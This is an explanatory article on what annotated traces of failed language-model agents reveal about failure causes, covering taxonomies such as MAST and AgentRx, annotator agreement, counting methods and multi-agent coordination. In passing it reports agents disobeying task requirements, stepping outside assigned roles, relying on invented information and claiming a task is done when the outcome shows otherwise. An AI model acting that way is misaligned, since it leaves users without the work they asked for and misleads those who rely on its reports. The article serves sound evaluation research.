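# What annotated traces of failed language-model agents show about the causes of failure

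## What is a failed agent trace, and how is its cause named?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step the model picks an action, usually a call to a tool such as a database, web browser or command line, then reads the result and picks again. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the tool calls, controls what the model sees and determines when the run stops. A trace, which some researchers call a transcript or trajectory, is the step-by-step record of one run. It contains the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

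Whether a run succeeds depends on the state it leaves behind, whatever the agent reports at the end. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare agents, typically report only this outcome, as a pass or a fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can hide recurring failure modes and even dangerous actions. Several research groups have therefore read the traces of failed runs and labelled what went wrong in each. A fixed set of such labels, with definitions, is called a failure taxonomy.

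### One invented run and its labels

Suppose an online shop has an agent that can look up and change orders. A customer asks it to cancel "the jacket order". The agent calls the lookup tool, which returns two open orders containing jackets, a navy one ordered on Monday and a green one ordered on Thursday. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the number of the navy jacket's order, and the tool confirms the cancellation. The agent tells the customer that the jacket order is cancelled, but the customer wanted to keep the navy jacket.

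Everything relevant is in the trace, and no two readers would disagree about the events. They could easily disagree about the label.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs, some of them by a retail agent that cancels and modifies orders much as this one does. One of their categories, "under-specified user intent", has three yes/no questions: is a specific piece of information missing, is it absent from everything the agent has seen so far, and did the agent go ahead without it or fail to ask? For the jacket run, the answer to all three is yes, so the cause is an underspecified instruction, although the third question is about the agent's conduct.

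Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied real sessions between software developers and coding agents and recorded the form of each failure separately from its cause. Under their scheme, the jacket run would be a case of misread intent caused by an underspecified instruction. They attribute 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes in their data to that cause.

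*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems of several agents. Its labels "fail to ask for clarification" and "no or incomplete verification" could also describe the cause of failure in the jacket run. The first belongs to a group called inter-agent misalignment, so anyone who chose that label and counted by group would record the jacket run as a coordination failure, even though it involved only one agent.

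For command-line agents, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "false premise" for acting on an unverified assumption and "premature action" for acting before basic verification. Either label would fit here, though neither refers to the customer's wording.

All of these labels are defensible, but they describe different things: what the request lacked, what the agent took it to mean, and what the agent should have done next. They also suggest different repairs. The shop could make customers choose from a list, require the agent to ask a question whenever a cancellation matches two orders, or wait for a better model. Two studies can therefore report very different causes for agents that behaved in exactly the same way, which is the main difficulty of the subject.

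If the run came from a benchmark, the fault may also lie with the person who wrote the task. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent can fail such a task through no fault of its own, and its trace may look like that of any other failure.

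### Five candidate causes

Five causes appear in one or more taxonomies, though their names and definitions vary. Small changes to the jacket run can illustrate each one.

| Cause | Definition | The jacket run, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | A tool, interface, service or data source behaves differently from what the agent could expect, outages included | After an unannounced update, the cancellation tool expects a position in the list where it used to expect an order number, and the wrong order goes |
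| Underspecified instruction | The request lacks information needed to do what the user wants | The run as told: two jackets, and nothing to show which |
| Lost context | The agent no longer uses information from earlier in the run when it needs it | Ten messages earlier, the customer said that the navy jacket was a present and had to arrive |
| Misread intent | The agent acts on a wrong interpretation of the request, whether or not the request was clear | The customer asks to cancel the return of the jacket, and the agent cancels the order |
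| Coordination breakdown | Two or more agents fail in how they share information or divide work | One agent learns from the customer that the jacket is green, but passes only the word "jacket" to the agent that handles orders |

By these definitions, the original run involves both an underspecified instruction and a misread intent. Tang and colleagues can record both, but Barke and colleagues cannot because they reserve their closest category, "intent–plan misalignment", for misunderstandings that do not come from missing information.

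Papers also differ on which failures they attribute to the environment. "System failure" in *AgentRx* covers connectivity problems, such as an endpoint that the agent cannot reach. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) also counts changes to an external interface. Under *AgentRx*'s definition, an agent that sends a once-valid request to a changed interface and gets a format error would probably be classed under "invalid invocation", which sounds like the agent's own mistake. Definitions of lost context vary too. Cemri and colleagues define it as an unexpected truncation of the conversation, while Tang and colleagues include any earlier constraint or decision that the agent fails to carry forward.

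Many failures fall outside the five. An agent may lack the knowledge for a task, ignore a clear instruction, misread a tool's output or skip a check.

The list also matters to people who test agents with robustness suites. These are sets of tests that deliberately change a task or its surroundings, for instance by rewording the request or making a tool time out, and measure how much worse the agent does. The people who choose the changes are guessing what goes wrong in practice, and they can check their guesses against labelled traces, which are an independent record of failures.

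### Symptom and cause

A symptom is the visible form of a failure, and a cause is the reason it happened. Li and colleagues describe a symptom with two possible causes, in which an agent's calls to a tool keep failing. The agent is the cause if it is ignoring an error message that shows what to change. If its request is valid and the external service has changed or gone down, the cause is in the environment. The two traces can look much the same until someone checks the request against the tool's current behaviour.

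A symptom can also appear many steps after its cause. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent's command to enter a code repository fails at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumes the command worked and builds an entire website in the wrong directory. The first error message appears at step 23, when the version-control program reports that there is no repository. An annotator who stopped at that message would blame the last command. Zhao and colleagues instead label whatever triggered the decisive error, the one that settled the outcome. Barke and colleagues similarly label the critical error, the earliest one from which the run does not recover.

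Causes are harder to agree on than symptoms. When two of the researchers in the study of coding sessions independently labelled the same 100 episodes, their labels matched exactly for 79% of the symptoms and 65% of the causes. The study also had a separate label for episodes in which the failure is visible in the log but its cause is not.

### How researchers build a taxonomy

Cemri et al. and Barke et al. both used grounded theory, a social science method that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers who use it derive their categories from the material rather than starting with a list of expected ones. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu et al. (2026) describe the method's stages for agent traces and automate them with language models.

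The work begins with open coding, in which an annotator reads a trace and gives each incident a short description that stays close to the events, such as "cancels one of two matching orders without asking". Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run, including those from which the agent later recovered, with the step number and a reason. Langfuse's *Error analysis*, a guide for developers studying their own applications, recommends a note on only the first thing that went wrong. Annotators who follow that advice won't record a missing check late in a run if something else went wrong earlier.

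The next step is constant comparison, in which the annotator compares each new incident with the existing codes, reuses a code if one fits and writes a new one if none does. The annotator also merges related codes into broader categories and splits any code that turns out to cover two things. Li and colleagues' rules were to merge labels that named the same mechanism and to split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. Such decisions affect the results. For example, Tang and colleagues folded "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction", partly because it made up only 0.11% of cases, so they count a developer's contradictory instructions as underspecified.

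The process stops at saturation, the point at which further traces yield no new categories. Researchers usually judge for themselves when they have reached it. Cemri and colleagues reached it with about 150 traces from five systems, which took each of six experts more than 20 hours. Lu and colleagues instead stop once the number of new categories has stayed below a set threshold for two rounds in a row.

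Either way, a taxonomy is saturated only for the kind of material its makers read. When Li and colleagues compared their own types with the 14 in MAST, 63% of the failure episodes they had collected from GitHub, the code-hosting site, fell into types with no MAST counterpart. Their material was engineering discussion, full of broken tools and interfaces, where MAST grew out of conversations between agents. (Cemri and colleagues do not present their list as complete.)

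After saturation, the researchers freeze the codebook. They stop changing the definitions, and annotators apply them to new traces and reapply them to old ones. Barke and colleagues labelled 45 runs from other collections using only frozen definitions, to see whether the categories carried over. Without a freeze, a label's meaning could change partway through, and the counts would mean little. But once the codebook is frozen, annotators have to put any new kind of failure under the nearest existing label or "other". For example, Lu and colleagues found agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out. An earlier human-made taxonomy of the same runs had no single label for this, because it sorted errors by module and the failure fell between planning and action.

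### Agreement, and labels from a language model

If two annotators with the same codebook label the same traces differently, the percentages that follow are worth little. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because two people who labelled at random would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

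Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed runs into "underspecified instruction" and "other". They both choose "underspecified" for 20 runs and "other" for 60. They disagree on the remaining 20, where each chooses "underspecified" for 10. Observed agreement is therefore 0.80. Each annotator used "underspecified" for 30 runs, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) gives the customary scale, on which this is moderate agreement, values above 0.6 are substantial, and values above 0.8 are almost perfect.

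Kappa can be low for rare labels even when annotators agree on almost every run. Suppose two annotators label 100 runs. Both mark one run as "lost context", and each marks two more that the other does not. They agree on 96 runs, but kappa is only 0.31 because chance alone would produce 94% agreement. Tang and colleagues reported plain percentage agreement for this reason.

Published values for agreement between annotators are often high. Cemri and colleagues report 0.88, and Barke and colleagues report an average of 0.89 over three pairs of annotators. Li and colleagues started at roughly 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundary cases were unclear. After calibration, two people working independently on 150 GitHub failures reached 0.65 for the type of failure.

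A high kappa shows that trained annotators apply the definitions in the same way, but not that the definitions identify the real cause. Cemri and colleagues discussed every disagreement and revised the definitions between rounds, which is good practice but also teaches the annotators a shared convention. Annotators trained on the *AgentRx* checklist would presumably all label the jacket run "under-specified user intent", and annotators trained on MAST might all choose "fail to ask for clarification". Kappa would be close to 1 within each group, even though the two groups chose different labels.

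Reading traces is slow, and the 170 runs in *AgentRx* took 62.5 hours of human work. Many studies therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the trace and the definitions, sometimes with a few worked examples, and returns labels with a reason for each. Cemri and colleagues labelled most of their 1,642 traces this way, after checking the judge against human experts on a small sample. How far to trust such judges is a separate question. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

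### What a percentage counts

Some studies give each failed run one label, for its critical or decisive error. Others attach every label that applies, so a percentage can be computed in two ways. Three imaginary runs show how the two calculations differ.

| Run | All labels that apply | Label for the critical error only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Underspecified instruction, failure to ask, missing check | Underspecified instruction |
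| 2 | Missing check | Missing check |
| 3 | Lost context, missing check | Lost context |

Three of the six labels in the middle column are "missing check", and every run has one. Missing checks therefore make up 50% of labels and appear in 100% of runs, while lost context makes up 17% of labels and appears in 33% of runs. With only one label per run, each of these two causes accounts for 33% of runs. A missing check is thus three times as common as lost context by the first two counts, and equally common by the third.

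If no run carries the same label twice, the share of runs with a given label equals that label's share of all labels multiplied by the average number of labels per run, which is two here. A reader needs that average to convert one figure into the other.

The main studies count different things. The 14 percentages in MAST add up to about 100 even though a trace can have several labels, so they are shares of labels. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of labels, and the share of runs with this failure is higher if the average trace has more than one label. The symptom percentages from the coding sessions add up to about 131 because they are shares of episodes, and an episode can show more than one symptom. An episode is one breakdown that drew a correction from the developer, and a session may contain several. Barke and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues assign one cause to each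 failed run, so their figures are shares of failed runs. Li and colleagues count single failure events and drew 1,196 of them from 467 GitHub issues and pull requests.

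## How much multi-agent failure is a breakdown of coordination?

Coordination breakdown is the only one of the five candidate causes that needs at least two agents. In a multi-agent system, developers split a job between language models with separate instructions, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester, and hope that the group will do better than one agent would. In MAST, the usual source for how often such systems fail, Cemri and colleagues place about 32% of all failure labels in a category called "inter-agent misalignment". But most of the labels in that category describe mistakes that an agent can make alone.

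### How the MAST team got its figures

The team collected traces from seven open-source frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate a software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a planner that directs other agents to find, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a toolkit for building conversations between agents, which the team used on mathematics problems, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants. The team published failure rates for six of the seven, and they ranged from 41% to 87% of tasks. (The benchmarks differed, so this is no ranking.)

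When three annotators tried out a first draft of what became the 14 failure modes on five traces, their kappa was only 0.24. They then split, merged and reworded the modes until they agreed on those five traces, and reached 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. The published value of 0.88 is the average of these two scores. On traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, which had not been used to develop the definitions, kappa was 0.79.

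OpenAI's o1 was the LLM judge for all 1,642 traces. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.58 when it had only the definitions and 0.77 when it also had worked examples. With the examples, it found 77% of the failure modes that the experts had marked, and the experts had marked 83% of those it found. The test used the experts' last round of labels, which covered five traces and 14 modes, or 70 yes-or-no decisions. A mode that accounts for 1% or 2% of labels would hardly have come up, so the shares of the rarest modes are the least certain.

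The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families and, in some runs, on the open models Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. These models are old, and the proportions of each type of failure may well differ in current agents.

The table shows each mode's share of all labels in the April 2025 version, for which the team had just over 200 traces, and in the final October 2025 version.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | April | October |
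|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement of the task | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a finished step | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the agent's context | 3.3% | 2.8% |
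| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise that it should stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on an assumption when it should ask | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.2% | 7.4% |
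| Inter-agent misalignment | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something another agent needs | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one step and takes another | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 7.8% | 6.2% |
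| Task verification | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Task verification | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and gets the check wrong | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The shares of some failure types changed a lot in six months. Failure to ask for clarification fell by almost half, and ignored input rose about tenfold from a tiny base. The definitions had not changed much, so the most likely reason is a different mix of systems, tasks and models. Frameworks also differ in how they fail. AppWorld's agents tended to stop too early, for example, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. A single share for "multi-agent systems" averages over these differences.

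### The labels that need a second agent

The largest part of inter-agent misalignment is reasoning–action mismatch, at 13.2% of all labels. A single agent can make this error, for example by planning to read a file and then deleting it. An agent working alone can also derail (7.4%) or fail to ask for clarification (6.8%), as in the jacket run. These three modes make up 27.4 of the category's 32.3 percentage points, or about 85%. Resets, withheld information and ignored input account for the other 5 points or so. A reset does not strictly require a second agent either, and excluding resets leaves 2.8 points.

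In one AppWorld trace, a phone agent withheld information that its supervisor needed. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent looked up the app's documentation, which gave the username as the account's phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported only that the credentials were wrong and asked for correct ones. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with them, and the task failed after more unsuccessful logins. A single agent with both the documentation and the user's details would have had everything it needed, so the division between agents contributed to this failure.

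Still, 5% may be too low. An agent may, for example, repeat a step because nobody told it that the step was done. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent lacks a piece of information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored a message, or the system may have managed a long context badly.

Failed checks are also hard to classify. In one ChatDev run, the agents whose only job was to review the program checked little more than whether the code compiled, and they approved a chess game that accepted illegal moves. The team classifies this as a task verification failure, but it could equally be called a failure to divide the work, since the reviewers did not do their part. The two failure modes for missing and incorrect checks make up 17.3% of labels.

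The team also deliberately left inefficiency out of the taxonomy. In another AppWorld trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, one at a time, although the Spotify agent could have fetched them all in a single action. This is clearly poor coordination, but it isn't counted in the percentages because MAST covers only correctness and completion.

The figure could be much higher as a share of runs. Resets, withheld information and ignored input could appear in as many as a quarter of traces if the average trace had five labels.

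### The 42% for "specification issues"

Some readers have taken MAST as evidence about vague instructions. In the April version, the largest category was called "specification issues" and held 41.8% of labels. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, repeats that figure and describes the taxonomy as covering design failures such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. The MAST team had invited this reading by defining the category partly in terms of "poor or ambiguous prompt specifications". Cemri and colleagues renamed the category "system design issues" in the final version, where it holds 44.2% of labels. The MAST project page still shows the old name and numbers.

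Repeated steps and failure to recognise completion make up nearly two thirds of the category and 28.1% of all labels. Either could occur even if the user worded the request perfectly. Another 11.8% of all labels are for disobeying the task specification, which by definition means breaking a stated requirement. Cemri and colleagues list four possible reasons for this: badly designed roles and workflows, a poor prompt from the user, a model that cannot understand the instruction, and a model that understands it but does not comply. Only the poor prompt would count as an underspecified instruction.

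In one example, the team tried to separate these reasons by asking ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word. ChatDev wrote a program with a small, fixed list of words. Because the request had only implied that a fixed list would not do, the team then asked for a game without a fixed word bank that picks a new word at random each day. ChatDev produced another fixed list, and the new program had additional errors.

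The failure mode closest to an underspecified instruction is not asking for clarification, which the team classifies as inter-agent misalignment. Its share is 6.8%, far below 42%, and that includes cases where an agent should have asked another agent rather than the user.

### Is the design of the system to blame?

Cemri and colleagues take the Wordle example as evidence that the fault lies in how ChatDev is organised. They also argue that better models will not be enough to fix multi-agent systems. Citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents, they say that a badly structured organisation can fail catastrophically even when its people are capable, and they expect the same of capable agents.

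The researchers tested the idea by changing ChatDev's design while keeping the same model, GPT-4o, and the same user requests. The original system succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks, which included simple games such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku. Rewriting the role descriptions so that agents would keep to their roles and respect the hierarchy raised success to 34.4%. Changing the workflow raised it more, to 40.6%. The paper describes the workflow change as an extra check of the program against the task's high-level aims, while the project page describes it as letting the work loop back to earlier stages, when previously it could only move forward.

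The original system solved 8 of the 32 tasks, compared with 11 after the other change and 13 with the new workflow. Part of the improvement could be luck. Even if the new workflow solved the same eight tasks as the original system, plus five more, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Neither change made much difference on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

If the gains are real, GPT-4o could build some programs under the new designs that it had failed to build under the old one, so the model was not the only limit. The gains are weaker evidence about coordination, because the larger one came from a change that added a better check, which would help a lone programmer too. The experiment also doesn't show whether a stronger model would have got the same programs right with ChatDev's original design. Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. Cemri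 and colleagues take this to mean that such systems need more fundamental redesign, but one would expect the same result if the model were the main problem.

In a November 2025 tutorial, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report a larger improvement in a simple system built with the LangChain toolkit. They used MAST labels to find its weak points, replaced a redundant agent with one the system lacked, and made the agents keep their state between turns. Performance rose by 53% with the same model. They changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered, and a demonstration system with a redundant agent presumably had a lot of room for improvement.

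### The same labels on a lone agent

If the failure modes under inter-agent misalignment mostly reflected trouble between agents, an agent working alone should rarely show them. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) in effect tests this, although that was not its purpose. It applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark for IT automation. In these runs, an agent had to diagnose incidents in cloud software, as an on-call engineer would.

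The system was almost certainly a single agent. Sebin and colleagues describe it as "an SRE agent built with Codex" (SRE stands for site reliability engineer, and Codex is OpenAI's command-line coding agent). The published setup guide for the ITBench agent describes a thin wrapper around Codex with diagnostic tools, and mentions no other agents taking part in the diagnosis.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
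|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Mean recall (share of the true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

This lone agent often showed what MAST classes as "inter-agent misalignment". With Kimi-K2, reasoning–action mismatch appeared in 92% of failed runs. The agent would often identify the right next step and then run a redundant or irrelevant command. Mismatch appeared in 94% of traces with GPT-OSS-120B and 31% with Gemini-3-Flash. About a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs also derailed, typically because a tool returned a minor error and the agent dropped the incident to debug its own scripts. Sebin and colleagues don't report checking these labels against human judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But mismatch and derailment together make up almost two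 thirds of MAST's inter-agent category, and both occurred here in a system with only one agent.

The results also bear on the argument about design, because the choice of model clearly mattered a great deal. The ChatDev experiment kept the model fixed and varied the system around it. Here all three models worked in the same kind of system, and mean recall ranged from 12.4% to 75.5%. The tasks are too different to compare the two effects. The choice of model also affected how often the agent lost context. As runs grew longer, GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate, while Gemini-3-Flash never lost its history. None of the three models is current any more, and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have the top scores on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA*, a benchmark derived from ITBench.

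Sebin and colleagues also found many of the same failure modes in successful runs. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained step repetition, the most common mode in MAST. Repetition is often sensible when diagnosing an incident, since an engineer may query the same metric several times to see whether a service is stabilising. Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, perhaps because it stopped checking too soon. Agents also departed from the required tool formats or order of steps and still found the cause of the incident. Some labels in any MAST count will therefore mark behaviour that did no harm.

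The post is less clear about incorrect verification. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure across all models, and report a 52% increase in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs compared with its successful ones. But they also list it as a recoverable mode, because it occurs in successful runs too. In an earlier post on the same data, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) called verification failures "near-universal".

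These statements can all be true, since a failure mode can be common in all runs and still be more common in failed ones. But if so, a bad check in a failed run is weak evidence that the check caused the failure. The list of fatal modes includes failure to ask for clarification, "especially" for Granite and Llama models, but the post gives no results for either.

### When agents debate

Coordination should matter most where agents do little except talk to each other. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question independently, then read one another's answers and explanations and revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debate tasks covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields. Teams typically had three, five or seven agents, running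 on open-weight models that ranged in size from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the researchers studied the 3,211 of these that went beyond the first round.

Language models labelled the debates, giving each one as many labels as applied. Three people also annotated each debate in a sample of 200 failed ones. On that sample, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. F1 penalises both missed and surplus labels and has a maximum of 1.

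Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4%. The most common of the more detailed labels was a wrong framing of the question that persisted after a correction (62.1%), followed by premature consensus (59.6%) and a failure by the moderator or hierarchy (42.9%). Errors peaked in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

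These figures are shares of debates, while the 5% from MAST is a share of labels, so comparing them does not show that coordination is a far bigger problem than it seemed. A figure near 95% was also to be expected, because a debate that runs for several rounds and ends on a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.

For comparison, Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were exactly as common in successful debates as in failed ones, at 35%. Premature consensus was not, with 20% of successes and 71% of failures, and persistent wrong framing rose from 8% to 60%. (The figures for failures differ from those above because this comparison leaves out programming tasks and weights the rest to match.)

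Part of the gap may come from the labelling. The labelling model was not given the outcome of the successful debates, but its instructions for the failed ones presupposed a failure. When the instructions imply that the group was wrong, the model can easily label the group's agreement as premature. Pitre and colleagues concede that the two procedures differ and interpret only the large gaps.

The agents' recorded answers are better evidence because they don't need interpretation. Across the six non-programming question sets, 44.2% of debates ended with a wrong answer, and in most of these the majority had been wrong from the start. Only 3.6% of all debates went from a correct majority to a wrong answer, while 20.7% went from a wrong majority to a correct answer.

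However, in 13.5% of debates a minority had the right answer at the start and failed to persuade the group. If we include the debates that lost a correct majority, at least one agent started with the right answer in between 31% and 39% of the debates that the group got wrong, depending on how much the two sets overlap. These are coordination failures, since the group had the answer and did not use it. In most of the other failed debates, it seems that no agent had the right answer at the start.

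A correct minority lost out in 28.8% of debates on ethics, compared with 1.8% of debates on medical questions, where the agents had more evidence to discuss. Pitre and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to agents that develop software or work mainly through shared files and tools, as the agents in most of the frameworks in MAST do.

They also compared setups that differed in only one respect, on the same questions. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Changing the team had much less effect. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but overruled correct minorities more often. Adding a supervisor stopped some groups from switching back and forth between answers, but the groups were not right more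 often. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

Nobody could have predicted this from the labels, because errors in using tools and evidence were about equally common in successful and failed debates. An agent cannot misuse a document it has never seen, so a missing fact leaves no error of its own in the trace. Instead, a reader sees a group agree too early on a wrong answer.

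## Which error do failed runs never recover from?

Most failed runs contain several errors, and so do many successful ones, as the ITBench traces showed. Counting every error therefore mixes the errors that made a run fail with those the agent soon corrected. Barke et al. and Zhao et al. instead label each failed run with only the one error the agent did not recover from.

The choice of which errors to count matters most for long runs. Barke and colleagues marked 52 errors in 39 failed runs of a retail agent, but 295 in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the general-purpose assistants in MAST. One Magentic-One run had 22 errors. Its browsing agent failed ten times to get information the task required, mostly for a specified date. The planning agent then proposed emailing somebody to ask, and was still proposing this 35 steps later. In a count of all errors, this run would count as much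 as 16 average retail runs.

### How annotators choose the error

After Barke's annotators mark every error in a run, they trace how the errors led to one another and look for the critical error, which is the earliest one the agent never recovered from. If the shop's agent had noticed the second jacket right after the cancellation and restored the order, the cancellation would still be an error, but not the critical one.

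In one example from Barke and colleagues, Magentic-One had to search a paper in PDF form. At steps 3 and 17, the browsing agent failed to download and search the file. The planning agent noticed and gave the job to a file agent, which saved a copy. At step 33, the file agent tried to open the paper at a path that did not exist, and the run got no further. Barke and colleagues call step 33 the critical error and label it "invention of new information". The two earlier errors were failures to follow an instruction, so choosing either of them as the critical error would have attributed the run's failure to a different cause.

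This run comes from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs, and its annotators had blamed step 3. Two papers describe the collection's labels differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) says they generally mark the first mistake, which a capable agent may later correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says they mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

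Other studies define this error slightly differently. *Aegis* (2025) covers 142 failed runs and labels the first subtask that the agent did not complete, leaving out slips the agent corrected. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, annotators label the earliest error that established the failure. When a search returns misleading evidence, they label the query as the error if it was wrong. Otherwise, they label the first step at which the agent misused the evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asks a language model to find the error without which the run could have succeeded.

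That last condition is what most people mean by a cause, but a trace cannot show whether it holds. Nobody reran the file agent from step 33 with the right path, and even then it might have misread the paper. So when Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable, they mean only that they saw no recovery from it.

Bi and colleagues got around the problem by inserting errors into successful runs to make them fail, which gave them 303 failed runs with known causes. These runs are useful for testing methods of diagnosis, but they can't show how common each cause is, because the researchers chose how often to insert each kind of error.

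### How the cause varies with the task

Barke and colleagues built their nine categories from three sets of runs. In τ-bench, a single GPT-4o agent serves customers of an online shop, who are played by a language model. The agent failed 39 of 115 tasks. Flash is a multi-agent system that follows a troubleshooting guide to diagnose recurring incidents in production cloud services. Magentic-One answers questions that require browsing the web and working with files. The held-out set consists of the 45 runs that the team labelled with frozen definitions. It has five runs from each of nine task domains in MAST and Who&When, including software development and mathematics.

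The table shows the cause of the critical error as a share of the runs in each set.

| Category | What happens | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent has what it needs but skips a required step or adds one | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invention of new information | The agent relies on something that nothing in the run supports | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
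| Invalid invocation | The agent sends a malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent misreads a result or overlooks part of it | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstands the goal or a constraint | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacks a necessary detail and does not obtain it | 33.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
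| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asks | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or a website's access rules block the agent | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| System failure | The agent cannot reach a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Number of runs | | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

The held-out column adds up to 97.7%, so one of its 45 runs apparently has none of the nine labels. The kappa of 0.89 measures agreement among three annotators who independently labelled 30 runs from the other three sets.

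Underspecified intent is the most common cause of failure in τ-bench, with 13 of the 39 runs, and accounts for 8 of the 42 in Flash. It does not appear in the other 89 runs, probably because of how the tasks are written. A τ-bench customer knows details that the agent needs and can supply them when asked, so an agent that does not ask can easily fail. The Magentic-One and held-out tasks are mostly self-contained problems, usually with no user to explain them. The share of failures caused by underspecified intent may therefore depend more on whether a benchmark includes a user than on how well agents handle vague requests.

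Thirty-five of the held-out runs come from MAST, where failing to ask for clarification makes up 6.8% of labels. The zero is compatible with that figure because the 6.8% counts every label in a run and includes cases where an agent should have asked another agent a question.

Misreading a tool's output is common in all four sets, accounting for 20.5% to 34.1% of runs. In one retail run, the agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, although the tool's response contradicted this. The category's breadth probably helps keep its share steady. It covers wrong inferences, arithmetic slips, partly read results and misunderstood messages from other agents. Apart from the misunderstood messages, none of these errors falls under the five candidate causes, since they can occur when the request is clear and the tool works as expected. The same is true of much of "instruction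 or plan adherence failure". Together, the two categories account for 41% to 67% of runs, depending on the set.

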